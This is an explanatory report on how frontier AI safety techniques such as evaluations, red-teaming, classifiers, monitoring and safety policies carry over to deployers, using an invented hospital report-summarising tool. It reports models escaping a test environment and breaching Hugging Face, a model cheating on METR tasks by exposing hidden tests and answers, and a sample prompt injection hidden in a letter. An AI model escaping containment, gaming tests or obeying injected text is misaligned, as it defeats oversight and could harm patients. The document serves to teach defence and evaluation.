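# Using frontier AI safety techniques outside the frontier laboratories

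## The techniques, the organisations and the terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train such models and offer them to others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Frontier AI safety techniques are the methods developers use to find out what their models can do, prevent people from misusing them and detect when the models go wrong. An organisation that puts an AI system to use is a deployer. Deployers now include hospitals, banks and government departments, whose concerns are mostly more ordinary than those the developers designed their methods to address.

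One developer often serves all three. In October 2025 OpenAI announced in *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) that 2,500 staff of the UK Ministry of Justice would get ChatGPT Enterprise, its chatbot for organisations. Two months later OpenAI (2025) announced the same product for all 120,000 employees of the bank BBVA, and in January 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced a version for hospitals, with Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the early customers. Suppose all three products use the same model, and it tends to supply a plausible figure when a document contains none. A doctor might notice this in a discharge summary, a banker in a credit memo and a civil servant in a case file, but none of them would hear about the other two cases. OpenAI might have noticed the problem in testing months earlier, or might never have tried the model on such documents. Nobody in this example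 has a full account of how the model fails.

### Model, application and harness

The model, the application and the harness are easy to confuse in the hospital product. The model is GPT-5.2, the trained system that takes in and produces text. The application is the whole product built on it: the model, the medical studies it can search, the hospital's own policies and care pathways, the templates for jobs such as discharge summaries, and the clinicians who use them. The harness is the set of tools, permissions, controls and processes around the model that let it do the job. Here it includes the search tool, the rules on which staff may see what, the audit logs, and any requirement that a clinician sign a summary before it goes out.

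Two hospitals can buy the same model and get different failures because one of them connected an out-of-date dosing guideline. The number of applications also grows quickly. BBVA's staff had created more than 20,000 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) by November 2025, about 4,000 of them in frequent use, according to OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025). A developer can hardly test every such application, though it can test the model they all use. A system is an agent if its harness lets the model take a series of actions through tools, such as looking up a record and then changing a booking.

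### The techniques

An evaluation is a structured, repeatable test of what an AI system can do (its capabilities) or tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three common kinds of capability evaluation in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The kind that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, the developer may stop there. If it does not, testers can look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that experts believe amateurs lack and would need to cause severe harm. The Forum's example for biological weapons is laboratory technique. The kind that takes the most resources simulates much of the threat from end to end. Novices attempt a stand-in for the real steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success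 measures how much the model helps.

Developers built these tests to learn whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks, and whether it could carry out AI research by itself. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Too little effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that these evaluations had greatly underestimated its models' capabilities.

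Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do. A model may be able to deceive its users but never do so, or do so only when it has a task to finish and the honest route is blocked. Developers want to catch misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its makers did not intend, before they trust the model with important work. Behavioural tests need a written standard to score against. OpenAI has one in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. When the company revised it in October 2026, it conceded that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. For medical uses, the standard has to come from medical experts. HealthBench, an evaluation that OpenAI uses for its hospital product, scores answers to realistic cases against rubrics written by physicians, which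 cover both factual accuracy and how a model handles uncertainty. When there are too many answers for people to read, testers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores them but makes mistakes of its own.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Attacks on AI are often just text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an emailed invoice, to redirect it. The original concern was misuse, but it now includes models escaping. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then had AI agents attack its own training environments, and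 the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still offered a limited route to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

A classifier is a model that labels inputs or outputs, for example as permitted or forbidden, so that the system can block the forbidden ones. Developers added classifiers because training a model to refuse is not enough. The Frontier Model Forum notes that someone who can retrain a model may undo its refusals with only dozens of harmful examples. Other safeguards the Forum describes include removing dangerous material from the training data and restricting who may use which abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic set out a design aimed at preventing misuse for weapons of mass destruction. In it, one classifier scores an answer as the model generates it. Slower checks follow,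 in which a model that needs little compute scans the text and a stronger one examines anything suspicious. A hospital that rents a model cannot filter its training data, but it can add a classifier. The Forum suggests that classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to organisations that configure their own AI systems.

Monitoring means continuously watching what a system does in use, which is necessary because no test before release finds everything. As of August 2026, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and the available reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier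 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was the company's own test on an incident whose course it already knew, so a live case from September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

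A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It guards against the familiar failure of collecting reassuring test results without working out whether together they justify going ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual arguments for frontier models: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. AI developers are still new to safety cases. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI describes them as an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

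### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a company's own rule for applying these techniques. If a model reaches a certain capability, certain protections must be in place before the company goes further. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The contents vary, but the usual outline is as follows.

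1. The company describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by guiding an amateur through making a pathogen.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the point at which that contribution would become serious.
3. It tests its models against the threshold at stated times, usually including before release.
4. If a model crosses the threshold, the company applies the matching protections, both against misuse and against theft of the model.
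5. It assesses the remaining risk and proceeds, or it stops.

Companies are most reluctant to write down the last step. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, compared the twelve policies. All twelve contained protections against misuse, but only nine stated conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

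Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed on hold while engineers upgraded the environments the jobs ran in. OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, saying that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups OpenAI's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests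 and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

The companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the latter on its own. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They graded written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score, and some of the policies have changed since. The law has begun to make the policies slightly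 more binding. California requires large frontier developers to publish a policy and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

Very little in these documents would apply to a wrong dose or an unfair loan refusal. The exceptions include Cohere and NVIDIA, which METR notes give weight to risks in particular fields. Both list unlawful discrimination. Anthropic's threshold for AI systems capable of serious sabotage mainly concerns AI used inside AI companies for now, but Anthropic expects that it may later apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings.

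### Who can see what

Besides the developer and the deployer, three other kinds of organisation are involved. Specialist institutes are public bodies that test frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of their access depends on agreements with the developers. Sector regulators oversee one field, such as medicines, banking or energy, and can generally regulate a hospital or a bank more easily than the company that trained the model. Private testers provide assurance, which is independent checking that a system or an organisation meets stated requirements. In 2026 one such tester, METR, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

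| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's internals, unreleased versions, its own test results, patterns of use across customers | What happened afterwards to the patient, the borrower or the claimant |
| Deployer | Its own application, its logs, its staff and the consequences of errors | The model's internals, the developer's unpublished tests, failures at other deployers |
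| Specialist institute | Models and documents that developers share, and its own results across several developers | Everyday use inside hospitals, banks and ministries |
| Sector regulator | Records and incidents at the organisations it oversees | The model itself and the tests behind it |
| Private tester | Whatever the developer opens up for a particular review | Everything outside that review |

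The developer's row is the fullest, and secrecy is only one reason. The best monitoring uses the model's internal activity, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet normally receives only its output. Some of the most instructive failures happen in versions that nobody outside the developer has, as when an OpenAI model reached the internet during training in September 2026. Computing power is another reason, since few hospitals would pay 20% more for every query, let alone pay for fleets of AI agents to attack their systems.

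The companies can also see patterns across customers. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI analysed anonymised conversations and found that most health-related ones in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which no single clinic could have learned from its own records. What OpenAI can see is limited, because hospitals keep control of patient data and OpenAI does not train its models on what hospital staff type in. The companies can also afford many expert reviewers. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 600,000 model outputs for OpenAI.

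Laboratories choose to keep some of this knowledge private. Anthropic publishes its safety roadmap with redactions, partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers about its current defences. Its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, get the full text. Keeping details from attackers is a fair reason, but the redactions leave a hospital's safety officer to judge a product from an incomplete account of its protections.

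One question for everyone outside the companies is which of these techniques carry over to fields they were not built for. It is related to an older argument about whether safety depends on a model or on how it is used. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives an early, cautious answer. It says that some practices may suit other AI organisations, but that capability thresholds with matching responses were designed only for frontier models. Part of the answer is that some of the techniques came from other fields. Red-teaming was a security practice before it was used in AI, and safety cases came from older high-risk industries, so a nuclear operator may have more experience of arguing that a system is safe than the company selling it a model.

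The other question is how public bodies can learn what the developers know and pass it to the people who run hospitals, banks and ministries. Here too, information has to go both ways, because the deployers and their regulators hold the records of what happened after the model gave its answer.

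## Deciding which methods and results carry over to another field

A hospital may borrow a method, a result or a threshold from a frontier developer. A method is a way of finding something out, such as a procedure for red-teaming. A result is a finding from using a method, such as that a certain model resisted a certain attack. A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer requires extra protection. Methods carry over best, results carry over under conditions that a deployer can check, and thresholds hardly carry over at all.

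This section and later ones use an invented example. A hospital receives thousands of medical reports a month, including scan results, pathology findings and letters from other clinics. It builds a tool on a frontier model that it rents and accesses over the internet. The tool reads each report, writes a short summary for the clinician in charge and suggests a date for any follow-up. If a radiologist has written "repeat CT in three months" at the bottom of the second page, the tool should include that in the summary and work out the date. It can look up the hospital's follow-up guidelines but cannot book anything. A clinician accepts the date or changes it. A few of the letters are in other languages.

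The errors that matter most are ordinary ones that can happen without an attacker. The tool might miss the radiologist's line, count the three months from the day the letter arrived instead of the day of the scan, or supply a plausible interval when the report gives none. Any of these could delay the discovery of a growing tumour.

Red-teaming this tool would follow the same steps as red-teaming a model for biological risks. Testers decide which harm they are looking for, give themselves the access that someone causing it would have, try many ways of causing it, record what worked, and try again after someone has fixed the fault. These steps aren't specific to biology. The test materials are, so testers would need new ones, and preparing them would take most of the effort. A virologist's questions can't be used to test how the tool handles follow-up dates.

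A test result is less informative about systems other than the one tested. Suppose a developer reports that its model ignored 98% of the prompt injections that testers hid in web pages. A hospital using that model has learned something about it, but the hospital's tool reads letters instead of web pages and gives the model different instructions and tools. The percentage for the hospital's tool could be higher or lower.

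Thresholds are the hardest to reuse. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document published with the models to describe their tests and safeguards, OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. That classification gives the hospital no reason to expect more or fewer missed follow-ups. The hospital needs its own threshold, probably an error rate, and even that might not suit another hospital. If the tool gets one date in 200 wrong, few of those errors will reach a patient where a clerk checks every date against the original report, but nearly all will where a busy clinician accepts forty dates with one click. The hospital can still copy the practice, found in frontier safety policies, of writing down before the tests which result would stop the launch.

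### The case for carrying results over

Products built on the same model inherit its faults, which the harness can at best correct. If a bank finds invented figures in its credit memos, a hospital using the same model should know about it, since it would be wasteful for every deployer to rediscover the same fault.

Failures found in another field are more informative than passes. If a model has failed a test elsewhere, a hospital knows what to look for and can check its own reports for the same fault in a few hours. A pass is weaker evidence because the hospital's documents may contain something the other tests left out. A sensible deployer would turn failures found by others into test cases and treat passes as, at most, a reason to test a little less.

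Test procedures can also carry over from one subject to another. Developers assess biological risks by comparing how novices perform with and without a model, and a hospital can use the same design to find out whether clinicians catch more follow-ups with its tool. Researchers have run such trials on medical advice and laboratory biology, and the results appear below.

### The case that safety depends on use

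Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take the opposing view in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself, and that a question about safety is meaningful only when it specifies a setting. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They see the same problem in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology.

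Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They argue that any model can be misused, so red-teaming should give early warning of what attackers can now do. They also want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that builds the most powerful attack it can may find that its model enables hacking and that it cannot prevent this, and would then have to admit it.

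That prediction about incentives has held up only partly. OpenAI itself announced Astra's hacking abilities in September 2026. The argument about context has held up better, but it covers less of the hospital's problem than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and they set aside overreliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. They allow exceptions even within misuse, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. A hospital that cited the essay as a reason to ignore a developer's tests would be misreading it.

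Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that it takes skill to tell which. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and aligning models is useful, so the two papers disagree less than their titles imply. The deployer still has to decide, for each measure, which level it belongs to.

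Older industries give a stronger reason for deployers to do their own safety work. In 2011 US bank supervisors told banks to manage the risk that a model they use is wrong or misused, and a bank could not hand that responsibility to the firm that sold it the model. Airlines run their own safety departments although Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. Hospitals report the side effects of drugs because some harms appear only in patients or drug combinations that the original trials did not include. In each case the people who operate the product see conditions that its maker cannot. The developer of the hospital's model does not know that one clinic puts its recommendations on a separate page, or that staff have stopped opening the original reports because the summaries are usually right. Staff can fall into that habit over months, so a test at the time of purchase would miss it.

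Some safety work should stay with the developer or the company that hosts the model. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, requires the model's weights (the numbers set by training), copies saved during training and a great deal of computing power. Making the servers that run the model fail safely requires access to those servers. Only the developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model, can see one attacker trying the same trick on hundreds of customers. A hospital's precautions are almost irrelevant to misuse that could kill very large numbers of people, because the attacker would use some other account, so the developer's controls have to stop it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a hospital that runs one on its own machines can inspect its internals, but it then has no developer watching for attacks.

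### One model, several scores

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a player has to discover by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize attributes the gap to the difference between two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to keep earlier work usable.

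This difference in memory affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but its products do run with those settings. ARC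 Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models from different developers under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% with that same Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

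A model's scores on puzzle games are almost no evidence of how well it handles scan reports, so the hospital can ignore the scores but not the settings. OpenAI recommends that its customers use its newer programming interface and retain the model's reasoning. If the hospital's supplier built the tool on the older interface, the tool might perform worse than published results suggest, and nobody reading the summaries could tell why. The drop in performance would probably be small for a tool that handles one short report at a time, but it could be serious if the tool had to follow a patient's history through sixty documents.

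The rule for counting successes can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests it would face, and in another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates depending on how it counted those attempts.

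| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these estimates as a robust measurement, so quoting 11 hours or 270 hours as the model's ability gives the figure more weight than METR does. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, and so could not fully automate AI research.

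GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. That rate would not carry over to a hospital, since METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect it. But the hospital could still face the same basic problem, because a model can get right answers in the wrong way without any intent to cheat. Suppose the hospital tests its tool on last year's patient files, which still contain the appointments that staff booked. The tool could copy those dates, score almost perfectly and then do badly on new reports, which have no booked appointments yet. The testers should remove the appointments before the test and check where in the report the tool found each date.

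### What happens when people use the model

Even a careful test of a model can mislead if the product depends on a person using it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes a large trial of people using chatbots for medical advice, run by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,300 people to work through scenarios either with a chatbot or with whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine or their own judgement. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

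The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The Express Tribune gives the main figures in *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*.

| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

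People with chatbots did no better than the comparison group at choosing the next step, and they may have done worse at naming the condition. Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, reports that people who used search engines named the condition correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with an average of 35% for chatbot users, a statistically significant difference. The models' own results were also worrying, because even when given the complete scenario they chose the wrong next step more than 40% of the time.

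Some participants left important details out of their conversations with the models. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a gallstones case in which a participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the model suggested indigestion. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from users leaving out information like this. The models could also give different advice for similar descriptions. Two participants described the same bleeding on the brain to GPT-4o. The one who wrote that it was the worst headache ever was correctly told to seek help at once, while the one who called it a terrible headache was told to lie down in a dark room. In other conversations, according to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the model named the right condition, but the participant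 didn't notice it or had forgotten it by the end.

The trial's percentages do not carry over to the hospital's tool. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were members of the public working from scripts, whereas the tool's users are clinicians. The tool also receives the whole report, so users cannot forget to mention details such as where the pain is. But a clinician can still overlook a line in a summary, just as participants overlooked a correct diagnosis in a chat, and small differences in a radiologist's wording could still change the tool's answer. Both faults are worth testing for, and the trial's design would suit the hospital well.

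The second trial addressed the opposite worry, that models might help people too much. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked whether language models help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models beforehand, but no instructions for the experiments. The people who judged success did not know who had used a model.

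Access to a model made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that access to language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, but a very large effect is unlikely given these results.

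The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning DNA. The group with the models and the group without them both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people who used the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

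*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial done on computers, gave a very different impression. Access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on written and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. Beginners with a model often came close to the model's own score or beat it. One likely reason is that they could submit the model's answer as their own, which isn't possible in hands-on lab work. The person's part also mattered in the Oxford trial, where the difficulty was passing information between the person and the model. A benchmark score should predict real performance best where the person has little to add or interpret, and worst where success depends on what the person notices, describes or does by hand.

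The hospital's tool is somewhere between these cases. Extracting a date from a report is close to what a model does alone, but the clinician decides whether to trust the date. The hospital should measure both. The next section describes how, drawing on a pilot in Singapore in which specialist firms tested applications at the organisations that used them.

### Reading a system card

For most deployers, the system card is the main source of results about the model they rent. It can run to hundreds of pages, much of it about weapons and AI research, so the hospital's safety officer can read it with a few questions in mind.

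- Which version did the developer test? The GPT-5.6 card covers three models, from Sol, the most capable, to Luna, the fastest and cheapest. If the hospital rents Luna, a result for Sol may not apply. The card also has a change log, so the date of the copy matters.
- Were the safeguards on? METR received both the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. Tests with safeguards off measure what the model could do. The hospital's staff will use the model with safeguards on, which might block a legitimate question about an overdose.
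- How much elicitation did the testers use? Too little can hide a dangerous ability, but a test of usefulness can mislead in the other direction. A model that had ten attempts and the highest reasoning setting will look better than the hospital's version, which gets one attempt on a cheaper setting.
- What tools and harness did the model have? A model that could search medical literature during the test may do worse without it, and one that had no tools may be exposed to attacks that the test could not have found.
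- In which language, and on what kind of document? A good score on English exam questions is weak evidence about a Polish discharge letter that someone has photographed.
- Who ran the test, and who could stop its publication? OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report before it came out. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

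If the answer to one of these questions is not on the card, the hospital can ask the developer. If the developer does not answer, the hospital should assume that the result does not apply and run its own tests.

In the European Union, organisations that intend to build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems have a legal right to some of this information. Article 53 of the EU AI Act (European Commission's consolidated text) requires the model's developer to give them enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act, although the developer may protect its trade secrets. The developer must also keep a technical file that includes how it tested the model and what the tests found, and hand it over if the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks.

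The Act's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of that second package, including the tasks the model is meant for, the rules on acceptable use, the release date, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate the model. The developer must also give some information about the data it used for training and testing. Test results are not on the list, so the hospital that will use the model has no explicit right to the developer's evaluations, although a regulator can demand them. The hospital could argue that it cannot have a good understanding of the model's limitations without some results, and the wording of Article 53 gives that argument some support.

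The duty has other gaps. Model developers owe it to those who build AI systems, so a hospital that builds its own tool would normally benefit, but one that buys a finished product would have to ask the seller. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model counts as posing systemic risk. Developers can meet the requirements by following the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whose transparency chapter covers both packages. The Act's *Recital 101* uses the shared-model argument to justify informing downstream builders, noting that one model may form the basis of many products whose makers need to understand it.

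### Sorting the techniques for the hospital tool

A deployer can sort the techniques by risk, access and context. A technique is worth considering only if the risk it addresses is present in the deployer's application. The deployer can do the work itself only if it has the access that the technique needs. If the result depends heavily on context, the developer's published findings cannot replace a local test.

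| Technique | Is the risk present? | Does the hospital have the access? | Does the result depend on context? | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for weapons and cyberattacks | Barely | No, they need rare experts and often special versions of the model | Less than most | Leave them to the developer and specialist institutes |
| Behavioural tests, for example for invented intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeat them on its own reports |
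| Trials with and without the tool | Yes | Yes, if staff have time | Heavily | Run a small one before launch |
| Jailbreak testing | Slight, since the users are known staff | Yes | Partly | Do a brief check and otherwise use published results |
| Prompt-injection testing | Yes, through letters from outside | Yes | Heavily | Test with altered letters |
| Classifiers and other checks on output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Add checks suited to dates and missing recommendations |
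| Monitoring of outputs and staff corrections | Yes | Yes | Heavily | Start on the first day of use |
| Monitoring of the model's internal activity | Possibly | No, for a rented model | Partly | Ask what the developer monitors |
| Interpretability and filtering of training data | Possibly | No, for a rented model | Less than most | Leave them to the developer |
| Safety case | Yes | Yes, though some evidence must come from the developer | Heavily | Write one for this tool |

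Another hospital could reasonably judge some of these entries differently. Jailbreaks get a low priority because clinicians have easier ways to find forbidden information than a tool for summarising reports. Prompt injection gets a high priority because people outside the hospital write some of the text that the tool reads. A hidden line in a letter telling the tool that no follow-up is necessary would be enough for an attack, and a developer's test on web pages would not show whether the hospital's tool would follow it.

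A hospital that faces the risk but cannot monitor the model's internal activity can still limit the damage an error could do by denying the tool access to the booking system. It can also make evidence from the developer a condition of the contract. If neither is possible, the remaining option is to use the tool more narrowly, such as to summarise reports while staff work out the dates.

The hospital has to sort the methods and results again whenever the tool changes. If the hospital lets the tool book appointments, the tool becomes an agent, and a missed line in a letter can lead to a wrong booking before anyone has read the summary. If the hospital lets patients ask the tool questions, jailbreaks become a more serious concern, and the Oxford findings about missing symptoms and overlooked advice apply much more directly.

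## Testing an application in the setting where it will be used

In February 2025 Singapore began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries, including healthcare, banking and technology. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They accepted only applications that were in use or due to go into use. An outside firm had to test each application as well as its underlying model.

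The AI Verify Foundation's account of the pilot is good evidence of how professional testers work, but it provides no evidence that the applications were safe or that testing improved them, because the organisers did not ask to see the results.

The hospital with the report-summarising tool can follow the same procedure. It chooses which risks to test for, picks a metric for each, obtains test data, decides who or what will score the output, tests the steps inside the tool, and then observes clinicians using it.

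### Choosing the risks

Many deployers in the pilot found it hard to decide what to test. Public lists of AI risks are long, and someone who runs a clinic or a call centre can't easily tell which entries apply. Some deployers started from a complete list and rated each risk for their own application, while others started by asking what mattered most to the people the application would affect. The AI Verify Foundation considers the first approach more reassuring where regulators are involved, and the second faster but harder to justify afterwards. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which draws on tests of several chatbots, recommends that organisations write a list of risks for their own circumstances.

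Inaccuracy was the most common risk, at 15 of the 17 applications. Harmful content and breaches of industry rules or internal policy tied for second, at nine each, followed by security and leaks of private data, at three each. This order makes sense because most of the applications summarised documents or looked up information, and in 12 of the 17 a person checked or used the output before it led to any action.

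Four of the applications show how much the choice depends on the setting. Changi General Hospital's tool summarised bowel examinations and recommended when to repeat them. Standard Chartered, a bank, used one to draft emails to wealthy clients. Tookitaki, a software company, sold an assistant for investigating suspected money laundering. Changi Airport ran a public chatbot for travellers.

| Application | Main risks tested | Test data | What scored the output |
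|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital's summaries | Wrong facts, wrong recommendations | About 100 past cases | Code that compared the output with specialists' answers |
| Standard Chartered's emails | False statements, breaches of bank policy | Invented client profiles, some of them unusual | An LLM judge, with experts checking a subset |
| Tookitaki's assistant | Wrong facts, misuse by staff | 400 invented alerts and 300 questions | A language model that extracted facts, then code that checked them |
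| Changi Airport's chatbot | False answers, harmful content, needless refusals | About 100 simulated conversations per topic, and about 27,000 hostile prompts | Automated judges, with people checking a sample |

Needless refusals, which concerned the airport, are easy to overlook. A chatbot that declines every difficult question avoids wrong answers but sends travellers back to the staff it was supposed to relieve. The hospital's tool could fail in the same way by writing "no clear recommendation" whenever a report was untidy. The hospital therefore needs to test for excessive caution as well as missed recommendations, wrong dates and invented intervals.

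### Choosing a metric for each risk

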